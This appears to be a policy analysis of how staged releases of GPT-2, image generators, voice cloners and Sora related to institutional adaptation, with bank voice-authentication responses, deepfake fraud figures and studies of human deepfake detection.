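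Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release as practice for more powerful systems. He said AI developers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had not been particularly useful for a model that others could easily replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

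GPT-2's release was a fairly successful rehearsal of gradual deployment. It showed that a developer could hold back a model for months, share it with outside researchers and persuade some competitors to do the same. But this is not evidence that the public prepared for synthetic media. The lack of visible misuse is also inconclusive, because caution may have prevented harm or GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much.

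### Stronger text models

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, seven months after the last version of GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as that version. Robert Trager, an AI governance expert at Oxford, told Nolan that gradual deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. OpenAI followed that pattern with the four sizes of GPT-2 but not with GPT-3.

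Releasing a model in progressively larger sizes did not become standard practice, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Companies instead tested models, added safeguards and then opened them to customers. Staged release continued as restricted access to a finished system. OpenAI says both GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT began as private betas.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. Five days later Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with it because moderators could not keep up with the plausible but wrong ones. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. Both institutions acted when AI-written text reached their own moderators and classrooms, more than three years after the full release of GPT-2.

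This looks more like a response to losses than to an early preview. Years of news about GPT-2 and GPT-3 might have made the quick bans possible, which would favor staging, but GPT-2 could not have given Stack Overflow much practice because it was bad at answering programming questions.

The technical defense from 2019 did not carry over either. In January 2023, OpenAI released a new detector for text from ChatGPT and similar systems. In OpenAI's own test, it recognized only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. OpenAI had tested the 2019 detector differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they fit its 2019 prediction that detection would become harder as models grew. Detection has held up less well than OpenAI's other recommendation, which was to look at where a text came from.

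GPT-2 is now mainly of historical interest. By 2024 anyone could train a model of its class from scratch for about $20, according to Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI. OpenAI released no other open-weight language model until 2025. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April of that year that OpenAI planned to release one, a few months after Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models.

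Looking back at GPT-2 in 2024, Clark, by then at Anthropic, concluded that the forecasts had been right about the kinds of risk. In an essay that Willison quotes, he wrote that people have been bad at predicting the timing, scale and severity of such risks. This makes it hard to decide when to delay a release, because a nine-month delay helps only if it falls shortly before the harm.

In 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit flaws in software. It gave early access to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. GPT-2's partners could not make a comparable repair, because a software patch cannot fix readers' susceptibility to synthetic text.

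### A waiting list and an open download

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and admitted people gradually from a waiting list. At first it told users not to share realistic faces. It also blocked attempts to generate images of public figures and, for a time, stopped users from uploading photographs of real people to edit.

In August 2022, Stability AI let selected researchers download the parameters of Stable Diffusion. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) put their number at just over a thousand and noted that the system lacked DALL·E 2's filters on public figures. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day.

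| | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| First limited access | April 2022 | Summer 2022 |
| Open to everyone | September 28, 2022, on OpenAI's servers | August 22, 2022, as a download |
| Pictures of public figures | Blocked | Allowed |
| Could the developer withdraw access? | Yes | No |

Twelve days into hosted access, the model leaked on 4chan, an anonymous message board where users made sexual images of celebrities. Solaiman's general explanation for such failures was that a developer that lets selected people download a model cannot monitor whether they pass it on. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters (2022).

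The accidental leak is a weak test of what happens when staging suddenly ends, because it hardly changed the date of general access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the abuse to August 17, and Stability AI made the whole model public on August 22 (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The public therefore lost about five days of preparation, too few for a newsroom or a school to do anything with.

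The difference between the two companies' policies mattered more. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a license that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a filter that was on by default but that users could turn off. The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people could run it privately on a good home computer.

Stability AI tried to tighten its controls in November with Stable Diffusion 2. Creative Bloq reported that the new version restricted some uses after people had made images of celebrities, including pornography, and that users complained. Anyone who preferred the August version could keep using it.

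The consequences have lasted. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a later study, examined the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of downloadable image models, including variants of Stable Diffusion and the newer model Flux. It found that 96% of the models made to imitate particular people targeted women. Many showed signs of being intended for sexual images, although the sites hosting them prohibited this.

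Four weeks after Stable Diffusion became public, OpenAI began letting users edit photographs of real faces, and nine days later it dropped its waiting list. OpenAI credited better safety systems. Competition may also have hurried the changes, but the dates alone don't show how much each factor mattered. OpenAI's restrictions did much less to protect the public once people could download a system without them.

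### What institutions did in 2022

The first widely noticed bans on AI-generated images came in September 2022, after Stable Diffusion's release. Andy Baio reported that month that online art communities had begun banning the images. Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers, banned them a couple of weeks later.

These institutions reacted within weeks, faster than almost any in the older cases. The art sites mainly wanted to keep machine-made images from crowding out their members' work, and Getty was mainly worried about copyright. The bans show how quickly a website can write a rule when a large volume of images threatens its business or its users, but they did little to help people tell whether a news photograph was real.

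News organizations moved more slowly. The Associated Press published rules on generative AI in August 2023, a year after Stable Diffusion's release. As in 1990, it extended its existing values to a new tool, telling its journalists to treat anything a generator produced as unvetted source material and not to use AI to alter photographs, video or audio.

China's government had started earlier. In January 2022 its internet regulator published draft rules requiring labels on several kinds of synthetic media, and the final version took effect in January 2023, less than five months after Stable Diffusion's release. But the draft appeared before DALL·E 2, so neither company's release plan can explain why the regulator began. Earlier deepfakes, or knowledge of where the technology was heading, are better explanations.

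### The Pope's coat and the Pentagon explosion

In March 2023 a picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer coat spread across social media. A construction worker in Chicago had made it for fun with Midjourney, a hosted image generator. Many people thought it was real, including the model Chrissy Teigen, who said so publicly. This was eleven months after the announcement of DALL·E 2 and seven months after the release of Stable Diffusion.

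Knowing that image generators exist helps viewers only when something prompts them to think of it, and an amusing picture of the pope in a coat gives them little reason to. Midjourney's control of its servers did not help either, because the image broke no obvious rule. The company suspended free trials within days, but its founder attributed the suspension to people opening throwaway accounts to get free images.

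Two months later, on May 22, a fake picture appeared to show black smoke rising beside the Pentagon. Twitter accounts with blue check marks spread it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 stock index briefly fell by about 0.3%. The local fire department and the Pentagon's police then said there had been no explosion, and the market recovered within minutes.

The defenses that worked that morning were old. Officials checked whether the event had happened, and open-source investigators noticed that nobody else near one of the busiest buildings in the Washington area had posted a picture of it. Both checks would work just as well against a flawless image. Investigators also pointed to a fence in the image that blended into the pavement, a kind of mistake that image generators now make much less often.

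Another defense had recently weakened. Twitter's blue check mark once meant that the company had confirmed who ran a prominent account, but by May 2023 anyone could buy one. Readers who had learned to trust the mark were worse off than if they had never trusted it. A week after the fake Pentagon image, Twitter began letting volunteers attach corrections to an image that would also appear on other posts containing it. The timing suggests that Twitter was reacting to the embarrassment, though it had probably started work on the feature earlier.

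The two episodes are too few to show whether viewers had become better at recognizing fakes since 2022. They also became famous because they fooled people, and a fake that everyone recognized would not have made the news.

### When two releases reach the same public

The five dates for these systems depend on what counts as a defense, especially for text.

| | Synthetic text | Synthetic images from typed descriptions |
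|---|---|---|
| Wide availability | 2019 for GPT-2; November 2022 for ChatGPT | August 2022 |
| First documented deception | October 2019, in Weiss's test | By March 2023 |
| First written norm | By December 2022, at Stack Overflow | By September 2022, at art sites |
| First routine check | Not established | Not established |
| First binding rule | January 2023, in China | January 2023, in China |

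For images, the lag was about a month to a norm and five months to a binding rule. These short lags can't be credited to either release plan, because no separate public was exposed only to the staged system. People on OpenAI's waiting list could download Stable Diffusion and send its pictures to friends who had never heard of either system. A newspaper that received a fake in October 2022 faced the same problem whether the fake's maker had used DALL·E 2, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion.

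The months from April to August 2022, before Stable Diffusion's release, come closest to a period when image generators were available only through staged access. Even then, the public could use other generators. DALL·E mini, a crude imitation by independent developers, became a craze in June, and Midjourney opened its test version to everyone in July. Since 2019, a website had also shown visitors realistic faces of people who did not exist.

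Comparing the harm from each product is more informative, because investigators can sometimes trace a picture to the system that made it. By that measure DALL·E 2's controls did well, since the known large-scale sexual abuse developed around Stable Diffusion. But the comparison probably overstates how much harm the controls prevented overall, because some abusers would have tried to get around DALL·E 2's filters if they had no alternative.

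In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT users in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. This was closer to an experiment, because the block had nothing to do with Italy's readiness for synthetic text. But four weeks gave schools and ministries little time to change their rules, Italians could use software that disguised their location, and text written abroad still reached them.

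## Voice and video generators, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's image generator had been available through a waiting list for four months when an open alternative was released for download. In voice cloning, the startup ElevenLabs opened its product to anyone in early 2023, more than a year before OpenAI described a similar system and explained why it was withholding it. OpenAI led in video generation when it previewed Sora in February 2024, but competitors let the public make realistic clips months before OpenAI did.

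### One voice cloner on sale, another held back

A voice cloner uses a short recording of someone speaking to read any typed text aloud in that person's voice. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) introduced Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds of speech. The company developed it in late 2022 and began testing it privately with a few partners a year later. One partner, HeyGen, translated videos into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice. Doctors at the health system Lifespan used audio from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumor.

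OpenAI required its partners to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. Partners could not let their own users clone voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. Before any broad release, it wanted a check that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices, and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

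In the announcement, OpenAI also urged institutions to phase out voice-based authentication for bank accounts, and called for public education about deceptive content, better ways to trace recordings, and policies to protect people's voices. Listeners could hear samples but not use the system, so this was close to a samples-only release.

OpenAI began showing policymakers its Voice Engine prototype in the summer of 2023, before announcing it publicly, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. This notice came late. By February 2023, Futurism had described ElevenLabs' voice cloner as cheap and popular, and people had already used it on 4chan and for fake Joe Biden memes. Holding back Voice Engine could not keep voice cloning scarce, but it did keep one more cloner off the market, and a product with ChatGPT's reach might have added many new users.

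ElevenLabs changed some of its rules only after a scandal. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, made with the company's software. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible and changed its policy on impersonating public figures the next month, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. The US Federal Communications Commission also made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal that February, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. The ruling applied an existing law that requires callers to get a person's consent before using an artificial voice.

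Both reactions preceded OpenAI's announcement. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that nobody needed limited testing to understand the risks, because criminals were already imitating children in trouble to get money from their parents. The objection is fair if the purpose of testing is to discover the danger, but weaker if the purpose is to find out whether consent checks work.

Few companies had adopted strong checks a year later. In March 2025, Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products, including one from ElevenLabs, and found that most had no meaningful safeguards against fraud or misuse. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* reports that Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs and three competitors in April 2026. Her questions included whether they used two protections OpenAI had named two years earlier: confirming a speaker's consent and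 detecting attempts to clone "no-go" voices.

### What banks did with the warning

Some banks identify customers on the telephone by their voices. The customer first repeats a phrase several times, and software turns the recordings into a voiceprint, a set of measurements of the customer's speech. On later calls, the software compares the caller's speech with the voiceprint. HSBC's *Voice ID*, an undated page for British customers, mentions more than 100 vocal traits and says fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". In the process it describes, the voice replaces the security number, so a caller needs only an account or card number and a convincing voice.

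In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice, made with ElevenLabs, to get into his account at the British bank Lloyds, where he could see his balances and transactions. Privacy advocates responded by urging banks to stop using voice authentication, according to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023). OpenAI gave the same advice 13 months later.

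US politicians reacted quickly too. Ten weeks after Cox's test, Senator Sherrod Brown cited it in a letter to the heads of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank, Vice reported. That July, Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and three colleagues wrote that the banks' replies revealed no "uniform and robust approach" to AI threats, and asked the federal consumer finance regulator to act (Senate Banking Committee, 2023).

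Banks had reasons to keep voice checks. HSBC UK (2021) said its system, which had more than 2.8 million active users, had prevented almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. The usual alternative is to ask for personal details, which criminals can often obtain. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center said in KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* that Social Security numbers, addresses and driver's license numbers were "all readily available". A bank that replaced voiceprints with questions about such details could be less secure.

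US regulators had also encouraged voice biometrics. Their 2021 guidance listed it as an example of stronger call-center security, though it warned against relying on a single method of authentication, according to Biometric Update's *US financial regulators cite biometrics in urging stricter customer authentication*. A bank that added voiceprints in response had spent money on a defense that voice cloning would soon weaken.

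New investment in voice authentication continued after OpenAI's advice. In May 2024, two months after the announcement, Bank of Ireland said it would spend more than €34 million on its telephone and customer systems. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* reports that the upgrade included voice authentication, which the bank expected to reduce fraud and waiting times.

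Altman raised the subject again at a Federal Reserve conference on July 22, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he said it terrified him that some institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authentication. He predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'* quotes him saying that "some bad actor is going to release it". If "it" meant a tool that could fool voice checks, ElevenLabs had already been offering one for more than two years.

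American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports on the publication's March and April 2025 survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes as a result. Another 47% said they were preparing for such attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. Among national banks, which are more likely to have seen an attack, 47% had changed their processes.

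These answers somewhat support the idea that warnings help, because nearly half of the respondents said they were preparing and didn't report that an attack had prompted them. But executives can count almost anything as preparation, and the clearest changes came from institutions that criminals had already targeted. Most of the bankers and analysts quoted wanted to keep biometrics but add other checks, such as requiring a PIN along with a voice match or monitoring how a customer types and swipes.

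Adding a PIN is a reasonable answer to OpenAI's warning if the bank requires both the PIN and a voice match, because a criminal with a perfect voice clone would still need the PIN. *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector*, from the finance industry's security body FS-ISAC, similarly lists voice authentication "without additional measures" as a risk. Whether a particular bank is safe therefore depends on what else it asks for, and banks seldom publish that in detail.

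By late 2026, voice authentication had lost some suppliers but had not disappeared. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its Voice ID service in May 2025 and scheduled support to end on May 20, 2026. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Google removed references to its own product from its website in July 2025. These departures are weak evidence of a delayed response to cloning, because a consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* blamed Amazon's lack of investment and expertise, and Amazon directed customers to another supplier of voice security.

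By contrast, Microsoft then announced in *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) a feature that would let callers authenticate themselves by voice from September 15, 2026. The company promoted it as a way to reduce fraud.

A British decision from early 2026 suggests that the warning had done little to change some assumptions. A customer of first direct, an HSBC bank, complained that its voice system struggled with regional accents. In *DRN-5929733*, the Financial Ombudsman Service rejected his complaint and wrote that Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". The case was about accents and consent, not cloning, and staff had offered him another way to verify his identity. But an official body was still repeating a claim that Cox had disproved almost three years earlier.

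The US banking lobby had changed its language by July 2026, when Paul Benda told a Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association that seeing or hearing someone "can no longer be treated as proof of identity" (*Testimony of Paul Benda*, 2026). He said no single deepfake detector could solve the problem and described a combination of device data, behavioral signals, confirmation through a separate channel and human review.

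Confirmation through a separate channel can also fail when that channel is the phone. About 85% of consumers no longer answer calls from unknown numbers, according to surveys cited by ABA Banking Journal (2026), and two banks reported in an industry survey that 40% of calls that appeared to come from their numbers were fake.

### What the fraud figures count

Voice cloning enables at least two kinds of fraud. A criminal can imitate a customer to fool a bank, which is the danger OpenAI's advice addressed. A criminal can also imitate a grandchild, a manager or a bank employee to trick someone into sending money. Even if every bank abandoned voiceprints, the second kind would continue, because the victims are the real account holders and so pass the bank's checks.

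The best official US figures mostly concern people who were fooled this way. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center began counting AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Those losses were about 4% of all losses reported to the center that year.

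| Type of fraud in complaints mentioning AI | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $30 million |
| Technical and customer support fraud | $19 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19 million |
| Distress scams using a relative's cloned voice | More than $5 million |

Distress scams are the only category specifically about cloned voices, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* also reports. They make up less than 1% of the AI-related losses. Criminals also use voice clones in other categories, to confirm fake payment instructions by telephone and to imitate celebrities in some investment frauds. Losses from voice-clone fraud therefore total more than $5 million, but these figures don't show how much more.

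The FBI applied the AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI. Many victims never file a complaint, and the FBI thinks that many do not realize AI was involved. Some people may also blame AI for a call made by a skilled human impersonator, but the missed cases probably outnumber these.

Deloitte's Center for Financial Services estimated that generative AI would raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, according to American Banker. The 2023 figure is almost 14 times what the FBI attributed to AI two years later. The two organizations counted different things, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

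Other striking figures are even weaker evidence about cloned voices. Benda cites a survey of 14 large banks in which bank-impersonation scams rose 150% from 2024 to 2025, to an average of 26,196 per bank, but that count includes scams that needed no AI. In October 2026, criminals used AI impersonation to help steal €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) describes the theft as messaging fraud, so it may not have involved a cloned voice.

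The FBI did not track AI complaints before 2025, so its data cannot show whether losses rose or fell after OpenAI's advice. The data also do not separate customers whose banks accepted voiceprints from those whose banks did not. A regulator could collect that information from banks, and it would test the advice much better than the national total does.

### Sora's steps

OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in stages. On February 15, 2024, it published clips that Sora had made from typed descriptions and gave access to safety testers and selected artists, designers and film-makers. Paying ChatGPT subscribers in many countries received a faster version on December 9. On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, which could also generate speech and sound, in an invitation-only app for the United States and Canada. On March 24, 2026, it announced that it would close Sora.

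In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora put a working connection to it on the website Hugging Face, giving the public access for a few hours before OpenAI intended. They complained that OpenAI was using them for unpaid testing and publicity. OpenAI suspended access the same day. It could do so because the model ran on its own servers, whereas Stability AI could not withdraw Stable Diffusion after it leaked.

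OpenAI added protections at each step:

| Period | Protections OpenAI introduced |
|---|---|
| February to December 2024 | Visible marks by default, provenance data, and limits on uploading pictures of people |
| December 2024 to September 2025 | Consent for using a person's likeness, moving visible marks, and a block on living public figures who had not consented |
| October 2025 | Limits that people could set on how others used their likeness, opt-outs for the estates of recently deceased public figures, and stronger blocks on imitating performers |

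Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records its origin. When OpenAI previewed Sora, it said it planned to include this data if it turned Sora into a product, and the December version had it. Clips also carried a visible mark, but subscribers to the most expensive plan could download them without it. Both protections help viewers only if they are still present when the clip reaches them.

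Sora 2 had a more ambitious likeness system. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of their face and voice, which the app used to confirm that a real person was present and to copy their appearance. They could keep the likeness private, share it with chosen people or open it to everyone. They could later withdraw permission and remove videos showing them, including other users' unposted drafts.

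The Sora 2 app launched with a protection that was supposed to stop users from making a fake of another person until that person agreed. With most other generators, people have to discover a fake of themselves and then ask someone to delete it.

### Complaints after the launch

The system had gaps that 19 months of previews and limited releases had not closed. OpenAI blocked videos of living public figures who had not consented, but allowed videos of what it called historical figures. Users made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his estate objected. On October 16, just over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI paused videos of King and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block those figures' likenesses.

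The safeguards also failed to block clips imitating a living actor, Bryan Cranston, who had not given permission. He took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, Cranston, the union, several talent agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its protections. OpenAI had also promised copyright owners more control over the use of fictional characters, after launching with a system that largely left it to them to opt out.

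OpenAI repaired these faults within weeks, while people still needed an invitation to join, and defenders of staged release can cite this as support. But OpenAI reported a million downloads in less than five days, so problems were no longer confined to a small trial by the time an estate or a union noticed them.

Watermarks, provenance data and likeness consent were in place before the releases they were meant to protect. The rules on depicting dead people and the stronger protection for performers came after complaints from people with lawyers, unions and access to the press. Artists and safety testers had tried earlier versions in the previews, but the King estate had no similar chance to object until users started making videos of King.

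Most of these protections do not count as adaptation, because they were changes to OpenAI's own product and did nothing about fakes made with other generators. YouTube's likeness detection comes closer to adaptation because it looks for a participating creator's face in uploaded videos, whichever generator made them, and lets the creator request removal. YouTube announced a partnership with the talent agency CAA on the tool in December 2024 and began opening it to creators in its partner program in October 2025.

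### Rival video generators

Sora's previews did not control what the public could use, because other companies were releasing generators throughout:

| OpenAI's step | What people could get from others |
|---|---|
| Preview, February 2024 | Runway's Gen-2 as a hosted service; Stable Video Diffusion as a download |
| No public access, summer 2024 | Luma's Dream Machine, Kuaishou's Kling and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha |
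| Release, December 2024 | Tencent's HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model published six days earlier |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Google's Veo 3, which had generated speech since May; Alibaba's open-weight Wan 2.2 |
| Closure announced, March 2026 | ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 |
| After closure, July 2026 | The open-weight MiniMax H3 |

In February 2024, Sora's sample clips looked far better than what the public could make, so the preview gave some notice of what was coming. That notice lasted about four months, until anyone could try Dream Machine in June. Kling became available internationally in July. These generators could produce realistic video of events that never happened without matching Sora in every respect.

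OpenAI had even less influence over open-weight models. Anyone who downloaded HunyuanVideo in December 2024 could adapt it to a particular person's face without any of Sora's consent checks. By October 2025, when the rules of Sora 2, the safest popular system, were getting the most attention, other systems were more useful for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan models dominated the sexual videos they could trace on CivitAI.

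Google had also introduced talking video with Veo 3, four months before OpenAI released Sora 2. Some viewers had therefore already had a chance to learn from Veo 3 whatever they might have learned from Sora 2's convincing speech.

### What changed when Sora closed

OpenAI closed Sora to save computing power, not in response to the public's readiness for fakes, so the closure at first seems like a useful natural experiment. If Sora had been the main source of convincing video, the number of fakes should have fallen after OpenAI withdrew the app in April.

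But the supply of good generators had not fallen. ByteDance had released Seedance 2.0, and Google and xAI continued to work on video. By July people could download MiniMax H3, whose rating implies that viewers would prefer Seedance 2.0 to it only about 53 times out of 100. MiniMax now supplies the strongest open-weight generator, and the leading hosted ones come from companies other than OpenAI.

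Closing Sora therefore barely changed what a determined person could make. It removed an easy-to-use app with a built-in audience, which may have reduced casual fakes for a while. It also removed one of the few systems that asked for consent before copying someone's face. Former users lost such protections if they moved to an open-weight model, but not if they moved to a generator with similar rules. Nobody has published a count of where they went.

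### Whether anyone used the warning time

OpenAI's defenders can reasonably argue that early exposure prompted action. Altman and Peebles wanted people to see convincing video before it became common, and Sora 2 quickly drew actors, estates and agencies into negotiations over consent. Sora's success also gave other companies a working example of likeness permissions. OpenAI kept its voice cloner private while telling banks exactly which practice to stop and why.

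The negotiations over Sora 2 support this case better than the advice to banks does. They began because people could see and share the fakes, and a written description of the app would probably not have produced the same reaction. But performers had been preparing for years. After a strike in 2023, SAG-AFTRA won contract terms requiring film and television studios to get actors' consent and pay them when making digital replicas of them. The contract predated the first Sora preview, so the dispute with OpenAI extended an existing norm to a new kind of company.

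Critics argue that the industry released stronger tools faster than it helped people deal with them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 in November 2025 and accused it of rushing out products without adequate protections. WITNESS, which helps people document human rights abuses on video, has urged governments and companies to prepare for deepfakes since 2018. Its director, Sam Gregory, has repeatedly warned that journalists and activists outside wealthy countries lack access to reliable detection tools and to experts who can interpret the results.

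WITNESS questions who benefits from a preview. A Hollywood union can use a few weeks of exposure to secure a joint statement with OpenAI. A local reporter who sees the same clips may learn that video is no longer reliable but still have no way to check a recording of a police shooting. Another six months of warning would help that reporter only if somebody used the time to provide tools, training or a person to call.

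The record for banks supports the same conclusion. The capability, a public demonstration and explicit advice were all available by March 2024, but banks still responded differently. Some added checks, Bank of Ireland bought a voice system, and first direct was still relying on one when the ombudsman ruled. Lack of notice cannot explain these differences. They more likely reflect costs, other security checks and the attacks each bank had experienced, although no survey has separated the effects of these factors.

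Financial incentives may also explain why institutions did less about scams on customers. The senators wrote in 2023 that victims often had no way to get their money back from banks or payment apps, so those companies bore little of the loss.

### Dates for voices and likenesses

| | Voice authentication at banks | Likenesses in synthetic video |
|---|---|---|
| Wide availability | Early 2023, with ElevenLabs | 2018 for face swaps; mid-2024 for realistic generated scenes |
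| First documented deception | February 2023, in Cox's test | By 2022, in fake videos of Presidents Zelensky and Putin |
| First written norm | 2021, in general US guidance on using several checks | By late 2023, in the US actors' contract |
| First routine check | Not established; some banks had changed their processes by spring 2025 | By September 2025, in Sora 2 |
| First binding rule | None specific to cloned voices established | By January 2021, in China's Civil Code |

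For voice authentication, the lag to a written norm is about minus two years, because the guidance came out in 2021, before ElevenLabs launched. This did not necessarily prepare banks for cloning, because the guidance treated a voice as one of the stronger checks, and following it could leave a bank more exposed. Banks may have introduced effective routine checks within two years of the launch, but the survey does not show what they changed.

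How long it took to protect people's likenesses depends on which technology we count from. The actors' contract came about five years after face-swapping software, but half a year before realistic generated scenes. Sora 2's consent check came about seven years after the software and a little over a year after the generated scenes. China's rule against using technology to forge a person's likeness predates the new generators, but its date is not evidence of how often courts enforce it.

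Newer laws and proposals still largely leave banks to decide whether to accept a voice as a password. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the European Union's AI Act lacks needed rules on identity verification. In the United States, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill introduced in March 2026, would set a prison term of up to three years for using digital impersonation to defraud others and have a federal working group recommend ways to detect and prevent such fraud. As Biometric Update describes the bill, none of its main provisions would stop a bank from accepting voice passwords.

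## Experiments on whether people learn to judge fakes

The acclimatization rationale depends on people becoming better judges of fakes as they encounter them. Experiments can test this well because researchers randomly assign people to see different clips, warnings or lessons. Release histories are weaker evidence because the public encountered several generators at once.

### Discernment and suspicion

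Suppose a researcher shows volunteers a mix of real and fake clips and asks which are fake. A volunteer who answers "fake" every time catches every fake, even if they can't tell real from fake. The researcher therefore needs both the hit rate, H, which is the share of fake clips that people call fake, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of real clips that people call fake.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two. It assumes that each clip gives the viewer an impression of fakeness, which is stronger on average for fakes, and that the viewer says "fake" when the impression passes a personal threshold. If the impressions from real and fake clips form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their peaks measures discernment:

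d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. A viewer who becomes more suspicious lowers the threshold, which raises both H and F but doesn't change d′.

In an invented example, viewers start with H = 60% and F = 30%, so their d′ is 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78. After a publicity campaign about deepfakes, H rises to 75% and F to 46%, so d′ is 0.674 + 0.100, almost exactly the same. The organizers could truthfully announce that people now catch a quarter more fakes, even though viewers are no better at telling fakes from real material and have only become more likely to call both fake.

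When fakes are rare, the extra doubt mostly leads viewers to reject more real clips. If 10 of every 1,000 clips are fake, these viewers catch six before the campaign and seven or eight after it. The number of real clips they wrongly reject rises from 297 to 455.

### How accurate people are

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest pooled estimate for pictures, combining 36 studies with 13,197 participants. People judged 56.1% of faces correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For a viewer who mistakes real faces for fakes as often as fakes for real faces, that is a d′ of about 0.3. In experiments that tried to improve detection, participants reached 62.2%, or a d′ of about 0.6, but these experiments also used different pictures and people, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of training.

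Pooled estimates for audio and video come from an older meta-analysis, *As good as chance* (Diel and colleagues, 2024), which covers 56 papers and 86,155 participants. It found that people recognized 62% of fake audio, 57% of fake video and 53% of fake images. These figures are hit rates, so they are not directly comparable with Stockner's 56.1%. The audio figure rests on only eight results, and its margin of error, from 38% to 83%, is too wide to establish that voices are easier to judge than video.

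"Slightly better than guessing" is a fair summary of how an average viewer does on an average fake, but it can be badly wrong for a particular generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people beat chance on both faces and voices, but that people who were good at one weren't necessarily good at the other. In *Is this real?* (January 2026), people outperformed a machine-learning detector on videos but struggled with images, which they tended to call real. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a 2025 review of 40 studies, found that accuracy varied widely and that researchers measured it in too many different ways to compare results easily.

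### Seeing the same fakes twice

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge 40 videos, half of them fake, and then to judge them again in a new order. After each judgment, a website showed them the right answer. The participants later did the same with 40 videos from another collection.

Hashmi and colleagues did not calculate d′, but their average error rates allow a rough estimate:

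| Collection and viewing | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb, first | 51% | 24% | 0.72 |
| FakeAVCeleb, second | 61% | 25% | 0.95 |
| DFDC, first | 47% | 28% | 0.51 |
| DFDC, second | 61% | 25% | 0.96 |

The participants caught more fakes without rejecting more real videos, so they got better at telling these real and fake videos apart. But Hashmi and colleagues did not test them on new videos, so the participants may simply have remembered some of the answers.

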